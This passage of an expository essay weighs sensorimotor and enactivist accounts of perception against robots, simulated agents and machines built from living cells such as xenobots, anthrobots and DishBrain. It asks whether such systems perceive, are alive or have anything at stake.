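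"A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness" proposes that seeing is a way of exploring that relies on practical mastery of sensorimotor contingencies, the ways sensory input changes with movement. It compares the brain to engineers who are remotely steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the cables. Their screens and dials no longer make sense, but they can press a lever, watch what changes, and gradually work out which readings come from the cameras and which from the robot arms. The brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve impulse marks it as coming from an eye rather than an ear. The two differ in how the impulses change when the person moves.

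Some contingencies depend on the sense organ. When someone blinks, the input from the eyes goes blank, and when they walk forward, the image on the retina expands. Blinking does not affect input from the ears, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. O'Regan and Noë hold that seeing and hearing differ because they obey different laws of this kind, not because they use different nerves. This is why devices that deliver camera images through the skin matter so much to the theory. Other contingencies depend on the object and its properties, such as its shape.

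### How a plate looks round

Seen from directly above, a round plate 24 cm across has a circular outline. Seen from 30 degrees above the table, its outline is only about half as tall as it is wide. The plate takes up about 23 degrees of the visual field from 60 cm away and about 11 degrees from 120 cm.

An oval plate, 24 cm by 12 cm, has the same outline from directly above as the round plate has from 30 degrees: half as tall as it is wide. The viewer can't tell the plates apart from that single outline, but can by moving. As the viewer leans back from overhead to 30 degrees, the round plate's outline goes from a circle to half as tall as it is wide, while the oval's goes from half to a quarter. For O'Regan and Noë, the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo if it or the viewer moved. People with normal sight are so used to these distortions that they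 hardly notice them. But one patient whose sight doctors restored after congenital cataracts was surprised that a round coin changed shape so drastically when it turned.

The perceiver's knowledge of these laws is practical. Nobody can list all the ways a curved surface should look as they walk round it, but people notice at once when new glasses make the surface shift in unfamiliar ways.

This approach is attractive for robots because some of the laws hold however the sensors are wired. If an eye moves along a long straight line, the same receptors stay on the line, so the input doesn't change. That would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled or the retina were corrugated. A robot with no information about the layout of its camera could therefore pick out straight lines by finding movements that leave its input unchanged.

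The American psychologist James Gibson had already tied perception to action in a different way, arguing in his 1979 book on vision that animals perceive affordances, the possibilities for action that their surroundings offer them. A chair affords sitting to an adult but climbing to a toddler. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes these possibilities as depending on both the situation and the agent's bodily capacities. William Warren tested the idea in 1984 by asking short and tall men which stairs they could climb without using their hands. Both groups judged that they could climb steps up to about 88 per cent of their own leg length. A robot can learn such limits too, and some reinforcement-learning systems (which learn by trial and reward) already learn which actions a situation allows. But a robot that correctly classifies a stair as too high for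 its wheels may have no reason of its own to go upstairs.

### Two kittens on a carousel

If perceiving is a skill, an animal should have to learn it by moving. Froese and Ziemke quote Noë's claim that a perceiver must move itself to test, and so learn, how its input depends on what it does. The best-known evidence is an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963.

Held and Hein used ten pairs of kittens. They raised eight pairs in darkness until the kittens were between 8 and 12 weeks old, and let the other two pairs see a room earlier while a holder kept them from walking. They then put each pair into a striped cylinder for three hours a day and kept the kittens in the dark the rest of the time. One kitten wore a harness and walked round a central post. A bar linked it to a small gondola carrying the other kitten, so the second kitten moved in the same way whenever the first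 walked or turned. Both kittens saw much the same stripes moving past, but only the first produced the movement by walking.

When the active kitten began to stretch out its paws as someone lowered it towards a surface, Held and Hein tested both kittens on a "visual cliff", a board across a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below the glass on one side and far below it on the other. In 12 trials each, the active kittens stepped down on the shallow side every time, while the passive kittens went to the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Most of the passive kittens also failed to put out their paws or blink at an approaching object.

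The experiment shows that seeing a moving scene is not enough for a kitten to learn to guide its steps and paws by sight, but it doesn't show that the passive kittens couldn't see. All the tests measured what the kittens did, and a kitten might see a drop without yet knowing how to place its feet in response. The passive kittens behaved normally after 48 hours of free movement in a lit room, which suggests that their vision was largely intact. Alternatively, they may have stopped paying attention, since nothing they saw in the gondola was useful to them. Richard Walk and his colleagues later found that kittens that couldn't walk about, but had toy cars to watch, did learn to avoid the deep side.

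The evidence from children has a similar limit. *Perception as self-organizing interaction* (Leisman, Roy and Alfasi, 2026) cites studies in which restrictions on infants' movement delayed or altered their depth perception. These findings concern how perception develops. An animal might need to move to learn to see and then be able to see without moving, just as people need lessons to learn to read but not to keep reading.

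### How an agent could work out that space has three dimensions

A robot that starts with no knowledge of its body can learn a surprising amount from sensorimotor contingencies, the ways its sensations change as it moves. The idea goes back to the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who asked in 1895 how a mind that knows only its own sensations and motor commands could form the notion of space. He answered that changes of place are the changes in sensation that the viewer's own movement can cancel. If a lamp moves to the left, the viewer can restore the original image by turning left, but no movement will restore it if the lamp turns from red to blue.

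Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this into a method for finding the dimension of space. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which reimplements it, sets out the steps. The agent first finds the inputs that never change while it keeps still, whatever happens around it. These report on its own body, like the feeling of where one's arm is, and it sets them aside. It then measures in how many independent ways the remaining inputs can vary in three situations: when only the agent moves (m), when only the surroundings change (e), and when both do (b). The number of independent changes that either could produce, and that movement can therefore cancel, is

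d = m + e − b

The formula works because adding m and e counts these shared changes twice, while b counts them once.

*A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated agent that consists of a head with two eyes. Each eye has 20 light-sensitive cells, so the agent receives 40 numbers at any moment. The head and each eye can rotate in three ways, which gives the agent 9 kinds of movement. Three lamps move over a sphere around the head, each in two directions (round and up or down), which gives the lamps 6.

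| What moves | Independent ways in which the 40 numbers can vary |
|---|---|
| The agent only (m) | 9 |
| The lamps only (e) | 6 |
| Both (b) | 12 |
| Changes that either could produce (d = 9 + 6 − 12) | 3 |

If all these movements had separate effects, b would be 15. It is 12 because turning the whole head has the same effect on the eyes as turning all three lamps together the other way, and a head can turn in three independent ways. The agent thus discovers three dimensions of rotation. If the head and lamps could also change position, the correct answer would be six dimensions, three of rotation and three of displacement. *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, a companion paper by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, extends the approach to a virtual rat that has sight, hearing and touch.

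The designers could work out these correct answers in advance. To estimate them, the agent made 1,000 small random movements in each situation, and Laflaquière and colleagues repeated the process 100 times. The estimates were good when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree and got steadily worse as the movements grew. Over larger movements, the relation between movement and sensory input is curved, and the simple method counts the curvature as extra dimensions. The researchers' first method for curved data never got m or b right. They found that the random movements had stretched the data much further in some directions than others, so they had the agent adjust its movements to explore more evenly.

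The result is impressive, since nobody told the agent what its sensors measured or how many dimensions to expect. But it depends on someone holding the lamps still while the agent moves, which a newborn animal can't count on. The method can also pick up things that aren't spatial. As the Neurorobotics Project points out, an agent can cancel a doubling of the light by partly closing its eyes. If the simulated head had an adjustable pupil and the lamps could all brighten together, the formula would give 4 instead of 3. The agent also has no use for the answer, which is just a number it has computed about its inputs.

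### An agent that looks before it decides

Randall Beer's simulated agent, which he analysed in 2003, does use what it senses. It can move only left and right along the ground, and it has to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Seven rays fan out from it, each measuring the distance to whatever it meets. The rays feed a small network of artificial neurons that follow the same kind of equation as those in Di Paolo's robot with swapped light sensors. Beer left the strategy to an evolutionary program, which bred from the agents that ended up closer to circles and farther from diamonds.

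The best agent classified the falling object correctly nearly every time. It first moved until the object was overhead, then swept from side to side beneath it, and then either settled under it or moved away. Each sweep changed what the rays measured, and those changes influenced the next sweep. Beer therefore had to analyse the agent's network, its body and the falling object together to explain how it told objects apart.

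He also swapped the object for the other shape mid-fall. After an early swap, the agent responded to the new shape, and after a late one it continued as if nothing had changed. In between, the outcome depended on the details of the fall. There was no single moment when the agent classified the object and then acted on the result, contrary to what one would expect from the inner-model account.

Beer's agent does more than a light meter, because it moves in ways that help it tell the shapes apart. It is harder to say whether it perceives them. His study shows that a system can discriminate by moving, without a separate stage that builds a description. It doesn't show that all discrimination works this way. An engineer could easily write a program that measured the object's outline from one position and then moved.

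### Whose know-how is it?

O'Regan and Noë introduced their idea of mastery with a missile guidance system that uses a camera to follow an aeroplane. If the missile turns left, the image of the plane shifts to the right, and if the missile slows down, the image shrinks in a predictable way. A working guidance system adjusts to these changes, so they say it "has mastery over" the relationships between the missile's movements and the image, though they put the phrase in quotation marks. They hold that to be visually aware of something, a creature or machine must also use this mastery in thought and planning.

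O'Regan has since developed this into a claim about what experience is, using the example of a sponge in *The Explanatory Status of the Sensorimotor Approach to Phenomenal Consciousness*. On this account, the sponge's softness consists in its giving way when someone presses it, so it makes no sense to look for a place in the brain that generates the softness. O'Regan argues that sensing has a vividness that thinking lacks because moving the body immediately changes the input, the world can change it without our consent, and sudden changes capture our attention. But someone who is chatting while washing up may not be conscious of the sponge's softness. To be conscious of it, they must have cognitive access to it, meaning that they use the fact that they are dealing with something soft in their decisions, plans or speech.

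O'Regan does not think missiles or thermostats feel anything, because they have no such access. But neither of his two ingredients requires a living body, so a robot that had both would have conscious experience. He thinks people resist this idea because they fear losing what makes humans special, and he compares their resistance to people's earlier reluctance to accept that life was a matter of chemistry.

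Thompson (2012), in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, replies that knowledge implies a knower. The missile's mastery is something observers attribute to it, because it does not produce and maintain itself. A bacterium swimming towards sugar does produce and maintain itself, so Thompson credits it with its own point of view. Like Froese and Ziemke, he applies to perception the conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for agency.

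| System | Guides its movement by sensorimotor laws | Has cognitive access | Maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light meter | no | no | no |
| Missile | yes | no | no |
| Beer's agent | yes | no | no |
| Bacterium | yes | no | yes |
| The robot O'Regan envisages | yes | yes | no |
| Person | yes | yes | yes |

O'Regan thinks the robot he envisages would have experience, while Thompson would say that there is nobody there to have it.

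O'Regan and Noë's own discussion of the missile gives Thompson some support. They remark that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's purpose. If a fairground bought the guidance system for a ride, it would want frightening lunges, and what had been mastery would now be a fault. The guidance system itself doesn't determine which standard applies, so whether it has mastery depends on what its owners want. O'Regan could reply that a sentry watches the road for a commander's purposes and still sees it. That is true, but the sentry could also use the same eyes to look for food or shelter, and would be in trouble without them.

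Thompson's second criticism is that cognitive access may explain how a carpet's colour becomes available to someone for thinking and acting, but not why seeing the carpet feels like that person's own experience. He also doubts that access in O'Regan's sense is necessary for experience. People deep in conversation sometimes notice a drill outside and realise that they have been hearing it for a while. Thompson thinks they were experiencing the sound before they attended to it, whereas O'Regan and Noë hold that they did not hear it until then. It's hard to see how an experiment could decide this, since asking people about the drill makes them attend to it.

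Noë and the philosopher Susan Hurley separated two questions: why seeing feels different from hearing, and why there is any experience at all. They claimed to answer only the first with the sensorimotor theory, and assumed that the agent experiences something. If they are right, we could use the laws that govern a robot's sensors to work out what its experience would be like if it had any, but not whether it has any. O'Regan's claim about robots requires an answer to the second question, and he has to rely on cognitive access for it. Thompson's requirement does not answer it, because a bacterium could maintain itself and have needs without feeling anything.

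### Seeing without moving

People who can't move can still perceive, which is an objection to the idea that seeing is a way of exploring. In 1947 the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a drug related to curare while a machine breathed for him. He remained conscious and could afterwards report what had happened around him.

Two findings about stillness also favour the theory, though neither is decisive. When experimenters use special optics to hold an image fixed on the retina, it fades within seconds. This shows only that the eye needs a changing input, which the world can provide by moving. In the 1970s John Stevens and his colleagues studied volunteers with paralysed eye muscles. When the volunteers tried to look to one side, the scene seemed to change position, although the image on the retina had not moved. What they saw thus depended partly on what they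 were trying to do, but one would also expect this if the brain used its own motor commands to update an inner model.

Sensorimotor theorists usually answer that perceiving requires know-how rather than movement. MacKay, a British scientist whose work inspired O'Regan and Noë, used the example of holding a bottle. Someone whose hand is still gets little sensation from the glass, but feels that they are holding a bottle because they are ready for what would happen if their hand slid up to the neck. A paralysed person could be ready in the same way. The reply is plausible, but it conflicts with O'Regan and Noë's first condition for vision, that the animal "must be exploring the environment", which a paralysed person isn't. If readiness is enough, a camera bolted to a wall might also count as perceiving if its computer stored the right predictions about the effects of movements the camera will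 never make.

Dreams seem to be a harder case. During the stage of sleep with the most vivid dreams, the eyes are shut and most muscles are paralysed, but dreamers have visual experiences. O'Regan and Noë mention dreams only in passing, saying that the laws of normal seeing fail in a dream (blinking, for example, has no effect) and that this gives an impression of something unusual. But most dreamers don't notice anything unusual until they wake up. Noë later made the better point that dream scenes tend to be unstable, as one would expect with no world to look back at.

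Dreaming isn't perceiving, however, because someone who dreams of a plate has the experience of seeing a plate without being in contact with one. Dreams therefore count against the claim that all visual experience consists in dealing with the world, but they leave open whether perceiving does. Whether a robot has experiences is thus a separate question from whether it is in skilful contact with its surroundings, though O'Regan treats the two together. A robot could have such contact without having experiences, and if dreams need only a brain, perhaps a machine could have experiences without such contact.

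### Does know-how bring the inner model back?

O'Regan and Noë try to explain seeing without an inner model, but they also write that the brain extracts laws from interacting with objects and that these laws code an object's shape. They also describe the missile as having stored programs for following different kinds of plane. A critic can fairly say that a stored record of how inputs change with movement is itself an inner model. Roboticists would call it a forward model, which predicts the input that will follow a planned movement.

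The best answer is to accept this and specify that the theory rejects a detailed inner picture. Such a picture of the table would have to contain the plate, its colour, the crumbs and everything else the person seems to see. Know-how about plates contains none of these details, but it lets the person find them by looking, so the table itself can serve as the memory. O'Regan supported this idea with experiments on change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a picture if a brief flicker hides the moment of change. The experiments are suggestive but not conclusive, because people might form detailed inner pictures of both versions and fail to compare them.

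Leisman and colleagues similarly accept that the brain predicts, but regard its predictions as a way of coordinating action over time rather than as a description of hidden causes. Rafiee and Sutton also include learned world models, which predict how inputs will change with an agent's actions, among the methods that capture part of the link between perception and action. So a robot with an inner model may still perceive in the sensorimotor sense. To judge whether it does, we need to know what the model predicts and whether the robot uses it to explore.

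### Perceiving without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think O'Regan and Noë should have given up talk of knowledge altogether. Something has content, in their sense, if it represents the world as being a certain way and so can be true or false. The number of rings in a tree varies reliably with its age, but the rings don't represent the tree as being a certain age. Hutto and Myin argue that nobody has explained how reliable variation in a brain could turn into content, and that basic perception doesn't need any. A frog that snaps at a fly responds to the fly without representing it truly or falsely. On their account, only an organism's past interactions explain how it now tends to interact, and content arises with language and shared practices.

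Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, try to describe such basic minds mathematically. They ask whether an agent's past pattern of sensing and moving reliably determines what it will sense next, rather than comparing its inner states with the world. If it does, they call the agent's set of distinctions sufficient. Imagine a robot that goes round a ring of four rooms and senses only whether each room is light or dark. If light and dark rooms alternate, this distinction is sufficient, because each always follows the other. If only one room is light, it isn't sufficient, because a dark room may lead to the light one or to another dark one. The robot then has to respond differently to all four rooms. Weinstein and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one smallest set of extra distinctions that makes the agent's set sufficient.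 Those extra distinctions depend on how the agent moves and senses as well as on how the rooms are arranged.

A supporter of inner models will say that a robot that distinguishes all four rooms has a map of them, and that if someone secretly carried the robot two rooms further on, the map would give the wrong location. Hutto and Myin would say that the robot was no longer coordinated with its surroundings, and that calling this an error of representation adds nothing to the explanation. They seem to be right about a machine this simple. It is less clear that the same account works for a person who wakes up on a train and wrongly thinks she has missed her stop.

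O'Regan objects that contentless interaction is too easy to find. The digestive system, the immune system and plants all sense and respond, as do missiles and thermostats, and he thinks it obvious that none of them feels anything, so he insists on cognitive access. Hutto and Myin can exclude the thermostat by appealing to biological function, since evolution shaped the frog's response to flies but not the thermostat's response to cold. But Beer's agent also descends from a long line of agents that a program selected for telling circles from diamonds. If any history of selection is enough, the agent perceives shapes in the basic sense. To exclude it, Hutto and Myin would need to explain why only natural selection counts, and the most obvious reason is that a frog will starve if it keeps missing flies.

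## Machines built from living cells

Since 2020 researchers have built machines out of cells from frogs, mice and people. These are harder to classify than a frog, which is alive, or than Beer's simulated agent and ordinary robots, which are not. Unlike an ordinary robot's parts, their cells are clearly alive, but whether the whole machine is a living individual remains open. Living parts are not enough to make it one, since a bag of donated blood is full of living cells and nobody thinks the bag is an organism.

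The accounts of life, action and perception given so far suggest four questions about each machine: who or what sets its boundary, whether it maintains itself, whether its activity helps it continue existing, and whether what it senses matters to it.

### Frog cells in a computer's design

Xenobots are named after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues first designed them on a computer, in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020). An evolutionary program began with random bodies made of small blocks, some passive and some that contracted rhythmically. It scored each body by how far it travelled in ten simulated seconds and replaced slow bodies with altered copies of faster ones. The researchers ran the program 100 times. They kept designs that still worked when the contractions were badly timed, and dropped those with narrow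 gaps, which developing tissue tends to close.

To build a design, the researchers collected stem cells from frog embryos, let them clump together, and carved the clump with forceps and a hot wire 0.013 mm thick. Where the design had to contract, they embedded cells that grow into heart muscle. The finished xenobot pushed itself along the bottom of a dish as the muscle beat. Six xenobots of one design moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. They covered significantly less ground when turned upside down, so their movement depended on the design and was more than random twitching.

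Xenobots also did things that nobody had designed. Their heart cells synchronized, although the simulation had treated the timing as noise, and the xenobots closed their own cuts. A 2025 review, *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, describes later tests in which a xenobot, cut about halfway through with a scalpel, closed the wound within 15 minutes. *Mortal Computation* (2023) treats this healing as a concrete example of what a self-producing computer should be able to do. But closing a cut mostly rearranges existing cells, while autopoiesis requires a system to make its own components, as each cell does.

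Kriegman and colleagues write that xenobots "self-maintain their externally imposed configuration". People choose the shape, and the cells join into a continuous tissue that keeps it. The cells also depend on one another. Researchers now mostly use simpler xenobots that consist of skin. In these, some cells regulate the balance of salts, and others release serotonin, which probably makes the cilia (tiny hairs on the surface) beat faster. Much of what goes on in a xenobot therefore belongs to it by Barandiaran and colleagues' test of mutual dependence. It is doubtful whether swimming does, because it depends on the other processes but has no obvious benefit for them.

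### Xenobots that assemble more xenobots

In 2021 the same group reported that xenobots could make copies of themselves (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021, *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*). They put 12 skin xenobots, each a ball of about 3,000 cells that swims with its cilia, in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together, and over five days they grew cilia and began to swim. The researchers then moved these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells.

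The process stopped after one generation in four of the five trials and after two in the fifth, because the offspring got smaller each time until they could no longer swim. Without parents in the dish, the loose cells never formed a xenobot. An evolutionary program then found a better parent, a C-shaped body that gathers cells in its mouth. Parents carved to this shape averaged three generations, compared with 1.2 for the ball-shaped parents, and the best trial reached four.

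Joshua Bongard, one of the researchers, told the radio programme Science Friday that xenobots "act like bulldozers", and he prefers to call the process replication rather than reproduction. The comparison is apt because the parent xenobots only bring finished parts together, much as the Truss Link robots grow by picking up ready-made bars. But the bars stay as they are, while frog cells in a pile stick, pack down and develop into a skin, so the offspring's own cells do most of the construction. Replicating also doesn't help keep the parents alive.

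### Living on yolk, with and without neurons

Every cell of an early frog embryo contains yolk, and xenobots live on it. Skin xenobots swim for 10 to 14 days, then shed cells and fall apart as the yolk runs out. They cannot replenish it in plain salt water. Like the first cell in the earlier table of energy stores, they maintain themselves but do nothing about their falling reserves.

Xenobots could be alive even though they don't eat. Adult mayflies don't eat either, and an ordinary frog embryo lives on the same kind of yolk until it can feed. But a mayfly flees from danger and looks for a mate, and the embryo is growing a mouth. A xenobot has little to do, so its surroundings can hardly be better or worse for it.

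*Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* (Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes "neurobots", which contain nerve cells. Embryonic frog cells turn into nerve cells if they stay apart for about three hours. The researchers placed clumps of cells that had been kept apart in this way inside a piece of embryonic skin before it closed into a ball. The cells grew into neurons that sent out fibres and showed activity. In half-hour recordings, 46 neurobots tended to be more active than 48 xenobots without neurons, and their movements were more complex.

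The researchers could not link particular neural activity to particular movements, partly because no two neurobots had the same wiring. Neurobots also had more active genes connected with visual perception, but this is not evidence that they see. They still lived only nine or ten days. The neurons apparently made their movement more complex but gave them no purpose for moving.

### Machines from human airways

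Xenobots come from embryos, whose cells are unusually flexible. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, got a similar result with adult human airway cells. The cells grew in a gel for two weeks and formed balls with cilia on the inside. The researchers then dissolved the gel and moved the balls to a liquid, where cilia covered the outside within a week. These "anthrobots" measure 0.03 to 0.5 mm across and swim at up to 0.05 mm a second. About half of the 2,281 balls never moved. The swimmers could cross a scratch in a sheet of human nerve cells and cause the gap to close.

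Researchers carved the first xenobots, but they don't carve anthrobots, so an anthrobot's boundary depends more on how its own cells grow. Some anthrobots, however, form when several growing clusters merge. In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) followed 28 starting cells or clusters in the gel. Sixteen never grew, nine ended up in merged balls, and only three grew into a ball from a single cell. Which cells make up an anthrobot therefore depends partly on which clusters happened to touch. *AggreBots* (2025) describes deliberately joining such balls in chosen patterns to control how they move.

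In their 2025 study, Gumuskaya and colleagues stabbed 23 anthrobots with a needle to test whether they repair themselves. Sixteen returned to their original shape, six recovered partly and one did not recover. All the recovery happened in the first 20 minutes, and the partly recovered ones improved no further over the next three days. Anthrobots that the needle had cut in two stayed in two pieces. This looks more like a dented ball springing back than an agent working to restore itself, although the tissue is alive. The researchers themselves think the repair probably follows from how sheets of such cells generally behave.

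There is better evidence that the whole affects its parts. The researchers used a chemical "clock" that estimates the age of tissue from marks on its DNA. Cells from a 21-year-old donor read as about 24 years old. After ten days as anthrobots they read as about 19, while the same cells grown as a flat airway tissue read as about 26. The samples were small, but the comparison with flat tissue suggests that the form the cells build changes the cells. Enactivists expect a living whole to constrain the processes that produce it in something like this way.

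Anthrobots live for 45 to 60 days, longer than xenobots, but they need more care. *Biological Robots* points out that frog cells survive in fresh water without food, while machines made from mammalian cells need a liquid with nutrients and growth factors. The researchers replace the anthrobots' liquid every three days. Anthrobots shrink at a steady rate regardless of size, so larger ones last longer.

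### Muscle and fungus as robot parts

Other machines use living tissue for one job in an otherwise artificial body. In 2016 Kevin Kit Parker's group at Harvard built a swimming ray 16 mm long from about 200,000 rat heart cells, a gold skeleton and a rubbery skin. The group had genetically altered the cells to contract under blue light. An operator steered the ray around obstacles by flashing light at different rates on its left and right fins.

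Here people made the body and set its boundary. The heart cells maintain themselves in a nutrient solution, but they don't maintain the gold or the rubber, and they gain nothing by swimming towards the light. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes a muscle actuator that, unlike an electric motor, gets stronger as it works. This is self-maintenance, but only of the muscle.

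In 2024 Anand Mishra, Robert Shepherd and colleagues at Cornell University grew threads of king oyster mushroom into the electronics of two robots, one on wheels and one with soft legs. A computer converted the fungus's electrical pulses into motor commands. When the researchers shone ultraviolet light on the fungus, its signals changed and so did the robots' movement. Light may well matter to a fungus, but the robots did not carry it to better conditions. If a robot took its fungus to a damp corner whenever the threads began to dry out, it would help keep the fungus alive, and the case that the fungus was acting through the robot would be much stronger.

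### DishBrain

The best-known machine of this kind, DishBrain, has no moving body. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues describe it in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). They grew brain cells on a chip covered in electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to meet a moving ball. Some chips carried about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos, and others carried up to a million human cells grown from stem cells.

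Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. The ball's height determined which of them fired, and its distance determined the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. If the paddle met the ball, all the electrodes gave a brief, regular burst. If it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

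This arrangement tested the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which implies that self-organising systems act to make their input more predictable. If neurons do this, the culture should learn to hit the ball, because misses bring unpredictable input.

The main experiment had 399 sessions and compared the first five minutes of play with the following 15. One set of control sessions used chips without cells, another used cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a third used random noise to move the paddle. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved. If the statistical tests compared the two parts of each session, the average gain was about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells (6.15/√101) and 0.9 for human cells (10.44/√138). These effects are fairly large by the usual conventions, but they measure the gain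 relative to its variation between sessions and don't mean that the cultures played well.

There are other reasons for caution. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they were not independent results. The human cultures also started out worse than the chips without cells, which accounts for some of their improvement. By the end, they had longer average rallies than every control group, but they beat only the random noise in the number of rallies of more than three hits. The cultures also seemed to start learning from scratch in each session.

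A second experiment, with 486 sessions, supports the view that the feedback mattered. Cultures improved over time when misses brought unpredictable stimulation, but not when misses brought silence or when the ball bounced back and play continued. This fits Friston's idea, but Kagan and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that regular bursts strengthen whichever connections were active just before and irregular bursts weaken them. In 2025 *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compared the cultures with deep reinforcement-learning programs. The cultures did better when the programs had only as much practice as a culture gets in real time.

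### Living cells in somebody else's game

DishBrain's cells are as alive as any others, since each keeps rebuilding itself and dies if it stops. Their survival doesn't depend on Pong. A culture can live for months without playing, and one that misses every ball gets the same nutrients as one that hits every ball. The ball, the paddle and the rule that they should meet exist only in the software, which is why Kagan and colleagues describe the culture's goal as "externally defined". The experimenters could have given the regular burst for misses instead of hits, and the culture would presumably have learned to avoid the ball, with no harm to any cell.

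A culture might still act for its own sake even though the experimenters chose the rule. A psychologist decides which lever gives a rat food, but the rat presses it because it needs to eat. The question is whether unpredictable stimulation is bad for a culture in the way that hunger is bad for a rat. If Friston is right, neurons tend to avoid such stimulation on their own, and the experimenters only made use of that tendency. But neurons could tend to avoid it without needing to. The experiments don't show that unpredictable stimulation leaves a culture worse off, and it is hard to say how it could be bad for a layer of cells.

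It is also doubtful whether the culture counts as an individual. Its neurons form a connected network, but the edge of the chip limits how far it extends, and people or machines supply everything it needs. In 2025 Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, began selling a computer containing human neurons. The pumps, gas supply and heating in its case do what an animal's body does for its own cells, and keep the neurons alive for up to six months.

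### The dispute over "sentient"

Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient, by which they meant "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected in the same journal, in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They challenged the central claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour, and argued that other scientists were right to react badly to it. When DishBrain first appeared, the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were "super cool" but were simple circuit responses one would expect.

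In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), Kagan, Razi and colleagues deny that they intended to oversell their work. They say they meant "sentience" as a modest technical term, just as "surprise" in Friston's theory is a mathematical quantity and not a feeling, and that the published paper defined the word. They concede that the original introduction left out earlier work that the critics had identified, and propose that future papers include glossaries and that the field agree on standard terms.

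A definition protects specialists from misunderstanding, but the philosopher Pär Segerdahl argues on The Ethics Blog that a technical concept of sentience must stay connected to the ordinary one to be a concept of sentience at all. The definition here is so broad that it would cover Di Paolo's simulated robot, which responded to light and rewired itself after he swapped its sensors. Few people would call that robot sentient. The critics therefore seem right about the word, though this doesn't affect the finding that the cultures changed how they played.

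### Which of these machines are living individuals?

| Machine | What sets its boundary? | Does it maintain itself? | Does its activity help it continue? | Does what it senses matter to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenobot | its cells, sometimes in a carved shape | until its yolk runs out | healing does, swimming apparently not | damage, at most |
| Anthrobot | its cells | for weeks, in a liquid people replace | healing does, swimming apparently not | damage, at most |
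| Ray with heart muscle | its builders | only the muscle | no | no |
| Robot with fungus | its builders | only the fungus | no | light may matter to the fungus |
| DishBrain | the chip | only the cells | playing does not | no good evidence |

Xenobots and anthrobots can reasonably be considered living individuals, though rather poor ones. They hold together as wholes, and they decay when their activity stops, whereas a robot doesn't decay when it is switched off. The case for considering them agents is much weaker, because swimming, their most conspicuous activity, seems to make no difference to how long they last. That could change if someone built a xenobot that swam towards food and digested it.

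### Levin's continuum

The biologist Michael Levin, whose laboratory at Tufts University helped make xenobots, anthrobots and neurobots, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether such things are organisms or machines. He places everything on one continuum of agency. In 2022 he suggested finding a system's place by asking what it takes to change its behaviour. One has to rewire a clock, but can reset a thermostat, train a dog and give a person reasons. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* similarly recommends testing how much a new life form can sense, decide and learn, then placing it on a scale like the one Rosenblueth and colleagues drew up in 1943.

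Levin (2026) goes much further in *Ingressing Minds*, arguing that the forms and abilities of xenobots and similar beings come from a space of non-physical patterns. He reasons that natural selection can't have shaped these beings as wholes, because they have never existed before. He thinks the patterns are non-physical in much the way that many mathematicians think truths about numbers are. On his view, some patterns are static, like mathematical truths, while others are active enough to count as minds, and a body is related to its mind as a physical object is to the mathematical facts that shape its behaviour. Since engineered things can also embody these patterns, Levin concludes that his framework "erases artificial distinctions between organisms and machines". He opposes both those who think organisms are just machines and those who think only organisms have minds.

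The puzzle he starts from has a more ordinary solution. Selection never shaped xenobots, but they are made of cells that evolved to stick together, beat their cilia and close wounds. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* makes nearly this point when it suggests that evolution produced cells able to form a frog's skin or, if left alone, a simple moving creature. Mathematics also helps to explain the result. A sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume, so surface tension pulls a clump of cells into a ball. But the tension does the pulling, so this example gives no reason to think that a geometrical fact could be a mind.

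Levin's continuum doesn't depend on these patterns, so it needs a separate answer. Enactivists can agree with much of it. They need not rule out a xenobot because a computer designed it, and they can accept borderline cases, since a system may produce more or less of what it needs. But Levin's scale measures how a system responds to intervention, while enactivists want to know whether it has anything at stake. A chatbot ranks far higher on the scale than a bacterium because it responds to reasons and the bacterium doesn't, yet only the bacterium has to keep itself in existence.

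The difference in organisation has observable consequences. Every xenobot of 2020 had a simulated counterpart with the same shape and much the same way of moving. Left alone for a month, the frog cells use up their yolk and fall apart, while the simulated body stays unchanged in the computer's memory. These consequences weaken a reply Levin could make, that we can test how a system responds, whereas "having something at stake" is a philosopher's phrase.

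## Whether cyborgs perceive through their devices

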